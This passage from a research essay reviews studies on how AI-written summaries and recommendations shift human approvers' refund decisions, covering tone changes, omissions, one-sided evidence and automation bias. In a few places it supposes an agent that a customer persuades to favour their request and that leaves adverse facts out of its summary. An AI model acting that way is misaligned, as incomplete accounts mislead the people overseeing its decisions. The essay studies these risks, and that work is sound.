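| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports that summaries changed the tone in 26.42% of cases and emphasised the opening in 10.12%. An earlier version, from July 2025, covered only the first four models in the table and gave rates of 21.86% and 5.94%. The researchers added the other two, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B, after a reviewer asked about models of those families. Averaging the table's columns with and without these two models reproduces both pairs of figures, so the overall rates depend heavily on which models are included.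 All six models are old or small by current standards.

Few of the changes were reversals. In the product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. The four original models turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary in only about 4% of cases. In the interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions.

Some of the measured changes are probably labelling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's label agreed with the reviewer's star rating 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and, independently, 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs would have different labels even if every summary kept the tone of its source. Three of the models had measured change rates between 14.5% and 16.0% on reviews. The number of false changes should be lower than this estimate, because a review with mixed opinions tends to produce a mixed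 summary, which makes the errors unlikely to be fully independent.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer likes a tablet's apps and customisable home pages, complains about storage and battery life, and says they are returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. But the summary mentions the good points, the bad points and the return, and it is hard to say what it gets wrong. A peer reviewer similarly argued that some changes of emphasis are reasonable editing, and that the paper had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues answered that people couldn't write summaries on the scale at which companies use AI. That answer is weaker for refund approvals, where a company may send only its larger cases to a person and could ask staff to write those summaries.

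AI summaries of other material seem to shift in a different direction. In *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, Holtz (2026) describes a study in which Quan and Shen found that AI summaries of TripAdvisor reviews for 905 hotels were more positive than the reviews. Holtz calls the result striking but questions whether it would hold with other sentiment measures, websites and models. Together with the Amazon results, it suggests that a company can't assume its agent's summaries will lean towards the customer. To find out, the company would have to compare summaries with conversations from its own disputes.

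In a dispute, the customer normally gives their account first, and the agent checks the records later. A summary that emphasizes the opening of the conversation therefore gives more weight to the customer's claims than to the results of the checks, even if it mentions both.

Alessa and colleagues found that telling Llama 3 8B to summarise without bias, skip nothing and leave the sentiment unchanged had little effect on framing. The share of summaries that changed the framing went from 14.5% to 15.2% for reviews and from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews. With the same instruction, the share of review summaries that emphasised the opening of the review rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. They tried 18 methods in total, some of them aimed at factual errors, and none improved every measure.

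### What shoppers did after reading summaries

Alessa and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether changes in tone affect decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or AI summaries of those reviews. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary, and in 52% after reading the original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

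Going from 52% to 84% is a difference of 32 percentage points, or an increase of about 62%. Both UC San Diego and the published abstract describe people as 32% more likely to buy, which treats the percentage-point difference as a relative increase.

The researchers chose extreme cases, in which the summary turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of summaries that get the tone badly wrong, rather than typical ones. Such changes occurred in about 4% of the review summaries from the four original models. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points, the average effect across all summaries would be only about 1.3 points, and summaries that made a product look worse would offset part of that. For an approver, the rare bad summary may still matter more than the average, because a single one can lead to an unjustified refund.

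The experiment also can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of content. A summary that turns a critical review into a positive one has probably left out some of the criticism, so participants were missing facts as well as reading kinder words. They were also choosing for themselves with no policy to follow, whereas an approver with the 30-day rule on the screen has less freedom, at least when the rule gives a clear answer.

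*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment, run from November 2024 to August 2025 with a website in Asia that sells cars at an average price of about $62,000. The 152,634 users saw either no summary of a car's reviews or one of six kinds of summary. The summaries listed either strengths and weaknesses or only strengths, and they carried a label attributing them to AI or to a human editor, or no label.

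Without a label, the positive-only summaries led to slightly more appointments with dealers than the balanced ones (about 2.7% compared with 2.5%), a statistically significant difference. Purchase rates were 0.12% and 0.10%, a difference that could be chance. Tone may still affect purchases, because its estimated effect on them in the study's statistical model was almost the same as on appointments (0.040 and 0.041). The purchase estimate was more than twice as uncertain because purchases were so rare.

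The pattern was different when a label told users that AI had written the summary. Positive-only summaries then led to fewer appointments than balanced ones (2.5% compared with 3.0%) but more purchases (0.12% compared with 0.05%). An approver usually knows that the summary comes from an AI agent, and approving a refund is a final decision like a purchase, so the purchase result is arguably the more relevant one. However, it is based on only 87 purchases in one group and 38 in the other. Holtz also warns that with so many groups, some comparisons will look significant by chance. As in the purchase experiment, the more favourable summaries left out criticism, so they differed in content as well as tone.

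### Better-written complaints to financial companies

The closest evidence that wording alone changes what people grant comes from complaints about banks and other financial companies. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, studied more than a million complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator that records whether the company gave the customer money or some other remedy. They used detection software to identify complaints that customers had probably written with a language model.

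After ChatGPT's release, companies granted relief in 49.3% of the complaints that seemed to be AI-written and 39.9% of those that seemed to be human-written. The customers who used AI may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the outcome. To account for this, Shin and colleagues used two measures of each customer's postal area that help predict who will use a language model: how many households have internet access, and how many residents speak a language other than English at home. If these measures affect relief only through the use of AI, they can help separate the effect of AI from other differences between customers.

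With this method, the researchers estimated that using a language model raises the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9), after also adjusting for the subject and content of each complaint. In complaints filed before ChatGPT's release, neither fact about the postal area predicted relief, which supports the method but can't rule out every other explanation. For example, ChatGPT may have led some people to complain who otherwise wouldn't have, and their cases may have been stronger or weaker than usual.

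The researchers therefore ran three experiments in which they tried to keep the facts the same. They took 20 real complaints and had ChatGPT edit each one in three ways, to make it clearer, more coherent or more professional. In the first experiment, 301 people each read five different complaints, some edited and some not, and rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money. Edited complaints scored 0.31 points higher. The difference was 0.32 points among 303 people with degrees who had worked in finance.

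The edited complaints in these two experiments could also differ from the originals in length. In a third experiment, Shin and colleagues had ChatGPT make 50 other complaints clearer and matched the edited and original versions for length. The effect among 406 people with finance experience was smaller, at 0.17 points. Length may explain part of the earlier effect, but the third experiment also used different complaints and edited them only for clarity, so we can't tell from these experiments whether length mattered.

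In a pilot study, 216 people rated real complaints on the same scale without knowing how the companies had responded. Complaints that had led to a payment scored 0.53 points higher than those that hadn't. Editing therefore changed ratings by roughly a third to three-fifths of that difference. That is a lot for a change of wording, although the fraction is large partly because participants were poor at telling the two groups of complaints apart.

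In these experiments, as in refund approvals, a person who wasn't involved in the dispute reads a written account and decides about money, and only the wording is meant to vary. The effect on approvers could be smaller, because the participants rated hypothetical payments and had no company policy or records to check, while an approver might have both. But the participants read the customer's own complaint, and readers may trust an agent's summary more because it seems to come from the company's side.

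Shin and colleagues don't know which complaints deserved relief, so their results can't show whether better writing improves decisions. Clearer wording could help readers understand valid complaints and approve more of them, but it could also make weak complaints seem more credible and lead readers to approve more of those.

An AI agent normally writes every summary in clear, professional language, however the customer writes. If the headphones customer sent six rambling messages, Summary A would still present the events in order. An approver who read it might be more generous than one who read the messages themselves. If this effect were the same for all customers, a company couldn't detect it by comparing their approval rates. It would have to give some approvers the summary and others the original conversation, and compare their decisions.

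### The same complaints with AI systems deciding

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) found much smaller average effects of writing style when AI systems made the decisions. Two language models rewrote complaints from the same US database in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. The styles were meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option, then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money.

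On Priest's 1,000 held-out test complaints, the systems granted money slightly more often when the style was associated with older, college-educated or better-off writers, but no difference exceeded half a percentage point. The systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly when Priest changed relevant facts, such as by adding a documented bank error. These results might apply if a company replaced its approver with an AI system, as in Project Vend, but they provide little evidence about human approvers. They also don't contradict the findings of Shin and colleagues, who made complaints clearer instead of imitating different kinds of people.

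Small average differences can hide changes in individual cases. When Priest compared two versions of the same complaint, the systems made different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Some of the rewrites had accidentally changed the facts. Two other AI models checked a sample, and one found changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites, while the other found them in 11.7%. Decisions still varied among the rewrites that neither model had flagged. Accidental changes could also affect any other experiment that relies on AI to rewrite a text without altering its facts, including the one with ChatGPT's edits.

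Priest also rewrote every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision, which is close to what an agent does when it summarises a dispute. The rewriting removed 94% of the gap between education levels and 87% of the gap between social classes in GPT-4o-mini's decisions, but it reversed two of the gaps in Jev's. It didn't make decisions on individual complaints more consistent. A standard format for case summaries might therefore make the treatment of different customer groups more equal, but some individual outcomes would still depend on chance differences in wording.

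## How missing context changes decisions

Summary A presents the phone call as fact, but a careful approver could still ask for proof of it. Nothing in the summary would prompt them to ask about the two goodwill refunds, which it never mentions. To correct for an omission, an approver has to suspect that something is missing and then guess whether it would help or hurt the customer. People do this badly, even when experimenters tell them they have seen only part of a case.

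### What summaries of customer calls leave out

Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Spot the BlindSpots*, had 20 language models summarise 2,500 real calls to contact centres in 12 industries. Another model, GPT-4o, then labelled each turn of the call and each statement in the summary on 15 dimensions, such as the topic, the speaker and the kinds of detail mentioned. Its labels were right 93.7% of the time when the researchers checked them against human ones. To measure omissions, they calculated coverage:

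coverage = labels found in both the call and the summary ÷ labels found in the call

If a customer gives an order number, a date, a price and a phone number, and the summary includes only the date and price, it covers 50% of the types of detail. The table gives the average coverage across all 20 models, with the dimensions grouped into the researchers' five classes.

| Class | Average coverage |
|---|---|
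| Content | Types of detail 54%, repetition 62%, topics 77%, solutions 85% |
| Structure | Length of turns 87%, position in the call 98%, order of events (not applicable) |
| Speakers and roles | Staff actions 67%, speakers 98% |
| Language | Hesitations 69%, complexity 83%, politeness 95% |
| Feeling and intent | Sentiment 83%, urgency 93%, shifts in emotion (not applicable) |

The 54% coverage figure is based on types of detail, not individual details. Three dates matter in the headphones dispute (days 5, 30 and 41), and a summary that kept only one of them would get full credit for dates. The share of individual details that summaries lose could therefore be higher or lower than 46%, although Mayilvaghanan and colleagues interpret the 54% as meaning that summaries omit nearly half of all named details.

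The 98% for speakers is also less reassuring than it looks, because a summary can cover both speakers by including something from each without making clear who said what. Summary A could score well here while stating the customer's claim of a phone call as fact.

The second measure, the fidelity gap, compares proportions. A summary can mention everything and still give some of it too much space:

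fidelity gap = ½ × Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

P(c) is the share of the call with label c, and Q(c) is the share of the summary with that label. Suppose a call is half neutral, a quarter negative and a quarter positive, while its summary is half neutral and half negative. The gap is ½ × (0 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. The average gap for sentiment was 0.19. The models consistently gave too much space to negative feelings and the early parts of calls, a tendency that Alessa and colleagues also measured in summaries of reviews and interviews. The models gave too little space to instructions and friendly conversation. An approver might then think a customer was angrier than they were, which could help or hurt the customer depending on the approver.

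The average call was about 24 times as long as its summary. Models that wrote shorter summaries tended to omit more, with a correlation of −0.62 between compression and coverage.

The calls were with human staff, and the researchers didn't test whether the omissions affected anyone's decisions. They also compared each summary only with its call, so if nobody on the headphones call had mentioned the earlier refunds, a summary without them could have had perfect coverage.

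### Why automatic checks miss omissions

Doctors increasingly use AI to write notes of their consultations, and the most common error in these notes is omission. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. They then tested whether a second AI model could find the omissions when given the transcript and the note.

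In one study, researchers built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. They removed a fact from one note in most pairs, and added or altered one in the rest. A checker succeeded if it scored the faulty note lower than the sound one, so guessing would succeed half the time. Eight checker designs succeeded 79% to 94% of the time on added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% of the time on omissions. When the checkers saw one note at a time, as they would in practice, none flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect notes.

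Fox and colleagues think the cause is that an omission leaves no text for the model to examine. They got better results by having the checker list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Both versions of this method still missed most of the faulty notes. One caught 24.6% of them and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound notes, while the other caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

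A company could use the same method on case summaries, but the list would have to include facts from the company's records. A checker who had only the headphones conversation would not know that a search of the call log had found nothing. An approver who sees only the summary is in a worse position than a checker with a list or a transcript, because they have neither to compare it with.

### Does repeating a claim give it more weight?

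Amazon shows AI-written summaries of product reviews. According to *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026), Amazon's software first finds themes that many reviews mention. It then measures how positive reviewers are about each theme, using only the reviews that mention it, and a language model turns the results into a paragraph. Reviews that mention none of these themes don't affect the summary.

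Grouping reviews by theme favours fake ones, because people paid to praise a product they don't care about tend to mention the same general merits, while real buyers describe their own experiences. In a set of older reviews that earlier researchers had classified, the fake ones were more alike and longer, averaging 61 words against 45 for the authentic ones. When Zhai and Ching grouped these reviews by theme, 50.35% of the fake reviews fell into a group, compared with 41.74% of the authentic ones. If half of a product's reviews were fake, fake reviews would make up about 55% of the grouped reviews.

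The difference was larger in Amazon's own data. Zhai and Ching found an average of 0.74 mentions of Amazon's chosen themes per review for products that a review-checking website considered suspicious, and 0.40 for other products. A review that mentions two themes counts twice, so these figures are not shares of reviews, and longer reviews have room for more themes.

The summaries of suspicious products were also more positive, by about 0.1 stars on a five-star scale, than those of other products from outside sellers with similar ratings on the same search page. After Amazon introduced the summaries in August 2023, the sales ranks of suspicious products improved by around 20% relative to other products, though other changes on Amazon could have contributed. A related comparison between products sold by Amazon itself and those from outside sellers supports the explanation based on fake reviews,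 because the differences in the summaries disappeared for items above about $100, where fake reviews cost more to buy.

This suggests that a summariser designed to find common themes can treat repetition as a sign of importance. It doesn't show that the headphones customer could make the phone call more prominent by mentioning it six times, because Amazon's software counts how many reviews mention a theme, and the six mentions would come from one person in one conversation. An agent may also write its summary directly from the conversation, without first extracting themes.

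The contact-centre calls give another reason for doubt. Coverage for repetition was only 62%, so the models often left out that somebody had repeated a point. A claim made six times might therefore appear only once in the summary, though it could still be more likely to appear than a claim made once. Neither study tested this, but researchers could do so by repeating a claim in otherwise identical conversations.

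### Judging a dispute from one side

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested how well people allow for arguments they haven't seen. They gave 137 students short accounts of six legal disputes. Some students, the "jurors", read the background and both sides' arguments, then voted. The others read the background, either alone or with one side's arguments, and predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The researchers repeatedly told these students that the jurors had seen both sides.

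Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, and those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. The jurors themselves predicted 11.3. In a later experiment, 203 students watched actors argue two of the cases on video, and the gap between the two one-sided groups grew to almost five votes (12.6 and 7.7).

Students who had seen one side were also slightly more confident than the jurors. Each student gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes, and these ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide for those who had seen one side and 11.1 for the jurors. But the students who had seen one side were no more accurate than the jurors, and those who had seen only the plaintiff's arguments were less accurate. Brenner and colleagues suggest that people feel confident when their information is consistent, as one side's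 story usually is. Summary A is consistent in this way because the reported fault, the 30-day rule and the recommended refund all fit together.

The arguments added no facts to the background that everyone had read. The students could have worked out much of the other side's case for themselves, but they still leaned towards the side they had seen. An approver who reads Summary A can't work out that the call record is missing. But the students were predicting votes, not applying a policy, and an approver who knows which evidence the policy requires may notice a gap more easily.

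The effect was largest when both sides had similarly persuasive arguments. This finding is tentative because it rests on only six cases, but if it holds, omissions matter most in close disputes, which are also the ones a company is likely to send to a person.

Asking people about the arguments they hadn't seen reduced the bias. In the last experiment, 149 students read one side's arguments in each of two cases. Their predictions differed by 7.1 votes depending on which side they had read, but by 2.7 when they first had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. On average they expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, so the bias seems to have come mainly from not thinking about those arguments. An approval form could similarly ask whether the company's records are likely to support the customer's account, which might prompt the approver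 to look for the call.

In practice, the approver may get no warning that the account is incomplete. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave 1,261 people an article about a school whose water supply was drying up and asked whether it should merge with another school. One group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. The other groups each read the neutral point and the three arguments for only one side, and were not told that anything was missing.

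Of those who read everything, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of those who read only the arguments for merging and 23% of those who read only the arguments against. People who read only one side considered their information just as adequate as those who read everything did, and felt just as able to make a good decision. They were also more confident in their recommendation, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65.

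Some participants then read the missing arguments. Their confidence fell slightly, and about two-thirds kept their original recommendation, while the rest switched. Missing information can therefore still change a decision when it arrives late, but an approver has to know that there is more to read.

### What silence can tell an approver

A suspicious reader might treat anything missing as bad news, and economists have an argument for doing so. Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods on a scale from 1 to 5, and each can either prove it or stay silent. Sellers with a 5 will prove it. Buyers then know that silent sellers have between 1 and 4, or 2.5 on average, so sellers with a 4 gain by proving theirs too. The same reasoning applies to those with a 3 and then a 2. In the end only sellers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers are right to assume the worst.

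Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to share it with another. Players shared favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. They based their decisions on how they expected the other player to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough when information was withheld, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. Approvers who never learn which refunds were mistakes also get little feedback.

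The argument for suspicion holds only if the silent party knows the fact, can prove it and wants to share it whenever it is good. An agent may never have fetched the customer's refund history, or may have left it out to save space. If the agent omits good and bad histories alike, the reviewer can't tell from the omission which kind the customer has.

An approver can infer something about a customer's refund history even when the summary doesn't mention it. In a hypothetical example, suppose 30 of every 100 customers have an adverse refund history, meaning one that might count against them. The agent mentions it in 12 of those cases (40%) and omits it in the other 18. The agent never mentions a clean history, so the summaries for the remaining 70 customers omit refund history too. Of the 88 summaries that omit it, 18 (about 20%) are for customers with an adverse history, compared with 30%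 of all customers.

A trusting approver who assumes that none of these cases has an adverse history is wrong 18 times, while one who assumes that all of them do is wrong 70 times. When a summary doesn't mention an adverse history, that is mildly good news in this example, because it lowers the chance of one from 30% to 20%.

The result depends on what the agent usually does with clean histories as well as adverse ones. In general:

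chance of an adverse history, given silence = p(1 − m) ÷ [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

Here p is the share of customers with an adverse history, m is how often the agent mentions an adverse history, and c is how often it mentions a clean one. With p at 30%, this gives:

| Adverse histories mentioned | Clean histories mentioned | Chance of an adverse history, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
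| 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 0% | 28% |
| 40% | 40% | 30% |
| 40% | 90% | 72% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% |

An approver who assumes that an unmentioned history is clean is right only if the agent mentions every adverse history, and one who assumes it is adverse is right only if the agent mentions every clean one. Approvers are unlikely to know how often the agent mentions either kind, and the rates may change from case to case. An agent that normally mentions 40% of adverse histories might mention only 10% after a customer has persuaded it to favor their request. The chance that an unmentioned history is adverse would then rise from 20% to 28%, but the summary would look the same to the approver.

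### The goodwill refunds and the missing call

Suppose the agent in the headphones dispute follows the pattern in the first calculation, and the company counts two goodwill refunds in a year as an adverse history. A trusting approver who reads Summary A will assume the customer has had no goodwill refunds. An approver who knows the rates will put the chance of an adverse history at 20%, which is still too low for this customer. Under the policy, though, the earlier refunds could reasonably affect only the size of a goodwill credit, not the $240 refund.

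The missing call record matters much more. Suppose that 30% of customers who say they phoned have no call on record, that the agent points this out in 40% of those cases, and that it never mentions a record when there is one. By the same arithmetic, when a summary doesn't mention the call log, there is about a 20% chance that no record exists. In that case, policy supports only a $50 credit, so approving the $240 refund overpays by $190. Averaged over all summaries that don't mention the log, the overpayment is about $39 per case, probably more than it costs to look up a call.

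This assumes the approver knows the call log is relevant. The same calculation would apply to the order date, the serial number or any other fact the agent might have left out, and an approver can't look up everything.

### The case for brevity

Giving approvers the whole file would remove most omissions, but they might not read it. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* describes a pilot study in which 104 people learned facts about a restaurant one at a time, starting with the most important. After five facts, 60% still wanted more, but 84% were ready to judge the restaurant before they reached the thirteenth. Approvers may need more or fewer facts to judge a refund. Either way, feeling ready to decide is weak evidence of knowing enough, because the people who read only half the arguments about the school also felt ready.

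Links to the full conversation only partly solve the problem of missing context. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links that came after it. An approver with a clear summary and a queue of other cases may also be less likely to open the full conversation.

Short texts also don't always lead to worse decisions. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studies AI assistants that remember a user's preference for brief answers, which can make them leave out important information. The language model GPT-6 Luna played a user who read the answers and made a plan. Another model judged 20% of the plans harmful or uninformed in the baseline condition and 23% in one of the conditions with brief answers. In the other conditions, the difference from the baseline could be due to chance.

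However, GPT-6 Luna could fill some gaps from general knowledge, and its confidence fell after some of the shortest answers. An approver could not learn from general knowledge whether this customer phoned on day 5. In at least 86% of cases, the model's responses also included a plan to check something first, but a busy approver may not do the same.

Better instructions can make summaries more complete, usually by making them longer. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested nine models with a prompt that warned them about the specific biases the team had found. Coverage rose by 3.6 percentage points on average. Six of the models wrote clearly longer summaries, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini improved with almost no change in length, and o4-mini improved while writing shorter ones. An AI judge gave all nine models' summaries lower quality scores with the new prompt than without it. A company that chose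 its prompt by such scores could therefore get less complete summaries.

An approver may be better off with a short summary than with the full file, depending on how much of the file they read. Suppose a short summary includes an important fact 40% of the time, and approvers notice 95% of what it contains. They then see the fact in 38% of cases. A full file that always includes the fact does better only if approvers find it there more than 38% of the time. A company could estimate how often approvers find such facts in the file by asking them, just after they decide, about one fact that appeared only there.

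## How a recommended decision changes approvals

Summary A of the headphones dispute ends by recommending a full refund of $240. Without the recommendation, the approver would still have the customer's story and the policy, but would have to reach a conclusion themselves. The recommendation could increase the chance of approval in three ways.

Approvers might treat an agent's recommendation as evidence. If the agent is usually right, its recommendation makes it more likely that policy supports the refund, as a colleague's opinion would. They might instead start from the recommended amount and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. For example, an approver who would have offered $50 unprompted might cut a suggested $240 to $150 and think they were being strict. Approvers might also accept the recommendation because it takes one click and they are unlikely to be blamed for following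 the system. All three can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

To tell them apart, a company would have to show reviewers the same requests with and without a recommendation, and then change something else.

| How the recommendation works | What to change | Pattern in the approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence | How reliable the agent is, and what approvers know about it | With a reliable agent, the justified approval rate rises and the unjustified rate falls. If approvers know the advice is random, neither changes. |
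| As a starting point | Give random advice, tell approvers so, and make both answers equally easy | Both rates still rise after "approve" and fall after "refuse", mostly in close cases. |
| As the easy option | How much work or blame a refusal involves | Both rates rise when refusing gets harder, although the advice is the same. |

In many queues, the recommendation adds little evidence. If the agent submits only the concessions it wants to grant, it recommends approval in every case, and an approver who knows this learns nothing from the recommendation. If the recommendation still affects approvals, anchoring or convenience is the more likely explanation.

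### Why loan specialists did better with a simpler score

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested different forms of AI advice on about 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. They judged real applications to the lender Home Credit, and the researchers knew which applicants had repaid on time. Participants earned a $0.10 bonus for each correct decision.

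After a practice round, each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they had only the application. In another they also saw an AI model's estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that the applicant would repay on time. In the other three they saw only whether this score was above or below a cut-off.

| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
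|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and full score | 69.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI model 82% of the time. The small advantage of the full score over no AI could be due to chance.

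Specialists made better decisions when told only whether the score was above or below 50 than when shown the full score. Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute this to the weight specialists gave their own reading of the application. The model had already used everything they could see, so the best strategy was to approve whenever its score exceeded 50. But a specialist with doubts about an applicant might ignore a score of 55. The message "above 50" covers scores of 55 and 95 alike, which makes the 55 look stronger and the specialist more likely to follow it. Most of the improvement came from approving good applicants whom specialists would otherwise have refused, which raised the justified approval rate.

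The other cut-offs didn't match the decision. An applicant with a score of 60 was more likely than not to repay, but the message that the score was below 70 sounded like a warning.

An agent's "approve" also doesn't show how close the case was. Leaving that out helps if approvers tend to overrule the agent when it is right, but does harm if the approver has noticed something the agent missed or the customer has persuaded the agent to approve. Applicants could not talk to the loan model, and the researchers told specialists how well it performed.

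The experiment also tested for anchoring. In a random 10% of cases, specialists saw the AI's signal before the application instead of after it. The order had no systematic effect on their decisions, which is evidence against a strong anchoring effect, although a weak one could have gone unnoticed in so few cases.

### Caseworkers who received wrong suggestions

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured how a wrong recommendation affects someone who would have been right without it, which the loan experiment doesn't show. The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. They answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food assistance programme's rules. Ninety-four caseworkers saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers had decided in advance which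 suggestions would be wrong. The other 31 worked without suggestions.

The table covers the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. It gives the share of correct answers.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |
| 4 easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| 11 medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

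Caseworkers got three-quarters of easy questions right without the chatbot, but fewer than a third right when the chatbot was wrong. They couldn't tell how good their chatbot was. Their perception of its accuracy had a correlation of only 0.04 with its real accuracy, and they followed good and bad chatbots about equally often.

From these figures one can work out how accurate a chatbot must be before its suggestions do more good than harm:

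break-even accuracy = loss from a wrong suggestion ÷ (gain from a correct one + loss from a wrong one)

For all 35 questions, the loss from bad advice is 19.5 percentage points and the gain from good advice is 34.9, so the break-even accuracy is about 36%. For the easy questions, the loss is 45.3 points and the gain is only 10.4, so the break-even accuracy is about 81%. The 81% figure rests on just four questions, but the reason for the difference is general. People who would usually be right alone have little to gain from good advice and a lot to lose from bad advice. Whether the headphones customer is owed $240 is an easy question for an approver who knows that no call is on record, but a much harder one for an approver who has only Summary A.

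The caseworkers also ignored many correct suggestions, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and think it comes from a lack of trust. Caseworkers can therefore accept too many of an agent's wrong suggestions and also ignore too many of its correct ones, and a company that fixed only one of these problems could make the other worse.

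Earlier research was more reassuring about professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In those four, experts did tasks that matched their work. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer and an incentive to finish quickly. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, so experience alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the bias. But they said only about half the questions resembled their daily work, and 37% failed an attention check. An approver who applies one company's refund policy every day might resist wrong advice better.

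The rate also depends on what researchers count. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, found that the AI improved performance overall but put automation bias at about 7%, counting errors that participants would probably not have made without the AI. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, although there may have been too few to detect a difference, but it brought participants' answers closer to the AI's wrong output. Similarly, a hurried approver might cut a proposed $240 refund to $200 when policy supports $50. A company that recorded only whether approvers accepted or refused the proposed $240 would count this as a refusal and miss the $150 overpayment.

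### When judges already had the evidence

Judges in Kentucky decide, usually within minutes and by phone, whether an arrested person must post money to leave jail. In early 2011, court staff could tell the judge whether an algorithm rated the person's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. A law that took effect that June kept the same risk calculation but recommended release without money bail for people rated low or moderate risk.

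Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change in the law to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the evidence behind it. A judge who already knew a defendant was a moderate risk learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. If recommendations influence judges only as evidence, the law should have had no effect on that judge's decisions.

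The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, from a baseline of 31%. Some of this may have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimates that judges were already doing so in about 80% of cases before the law. After accounting for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself still increased release without money bail by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Such releases were rare in those cases, so the increase was roughly 5 to 6 percentage points.

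Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. If someone they release commits a crime, they can say that they followed the state's advice. Other explanations also fit the data. Following the recommendation was slightly easier, because judges who departed from it had to give a reason, if only a few words such as "flight risk". The recommendation may also have anchored judges, or they may have wanted to respect the legislature's decision. An agent's recommendation carries less authority than a law, so it could affect approvers less.

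Fear of blame may be reasonable in companies too. In a laboratory experiment by Kremer, de Véricourt and Nikpayam, described in Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025), some participants decided whether to follow an AI's advice and managers set their bonuses. Managers paid less to participants who departed from the advice, even when doing so led to a better decision. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch ran an online experiment on why managers take advice and concluded in *Managerial advice-taking* that sharing responsibility mattered more than being accurate.

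What a company calls its agent may also affect how people check its work. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which HR and finance managers reviewed an AI's work less carefully when they thought of it as a coworker instead of software. This framing also shifted accountability away from people, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*.

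### The effort of disagreeing

Approvers may also accept a recommendation because changing it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Zendesk's screen adds this kind of work because staff can't edit a suggested refund.

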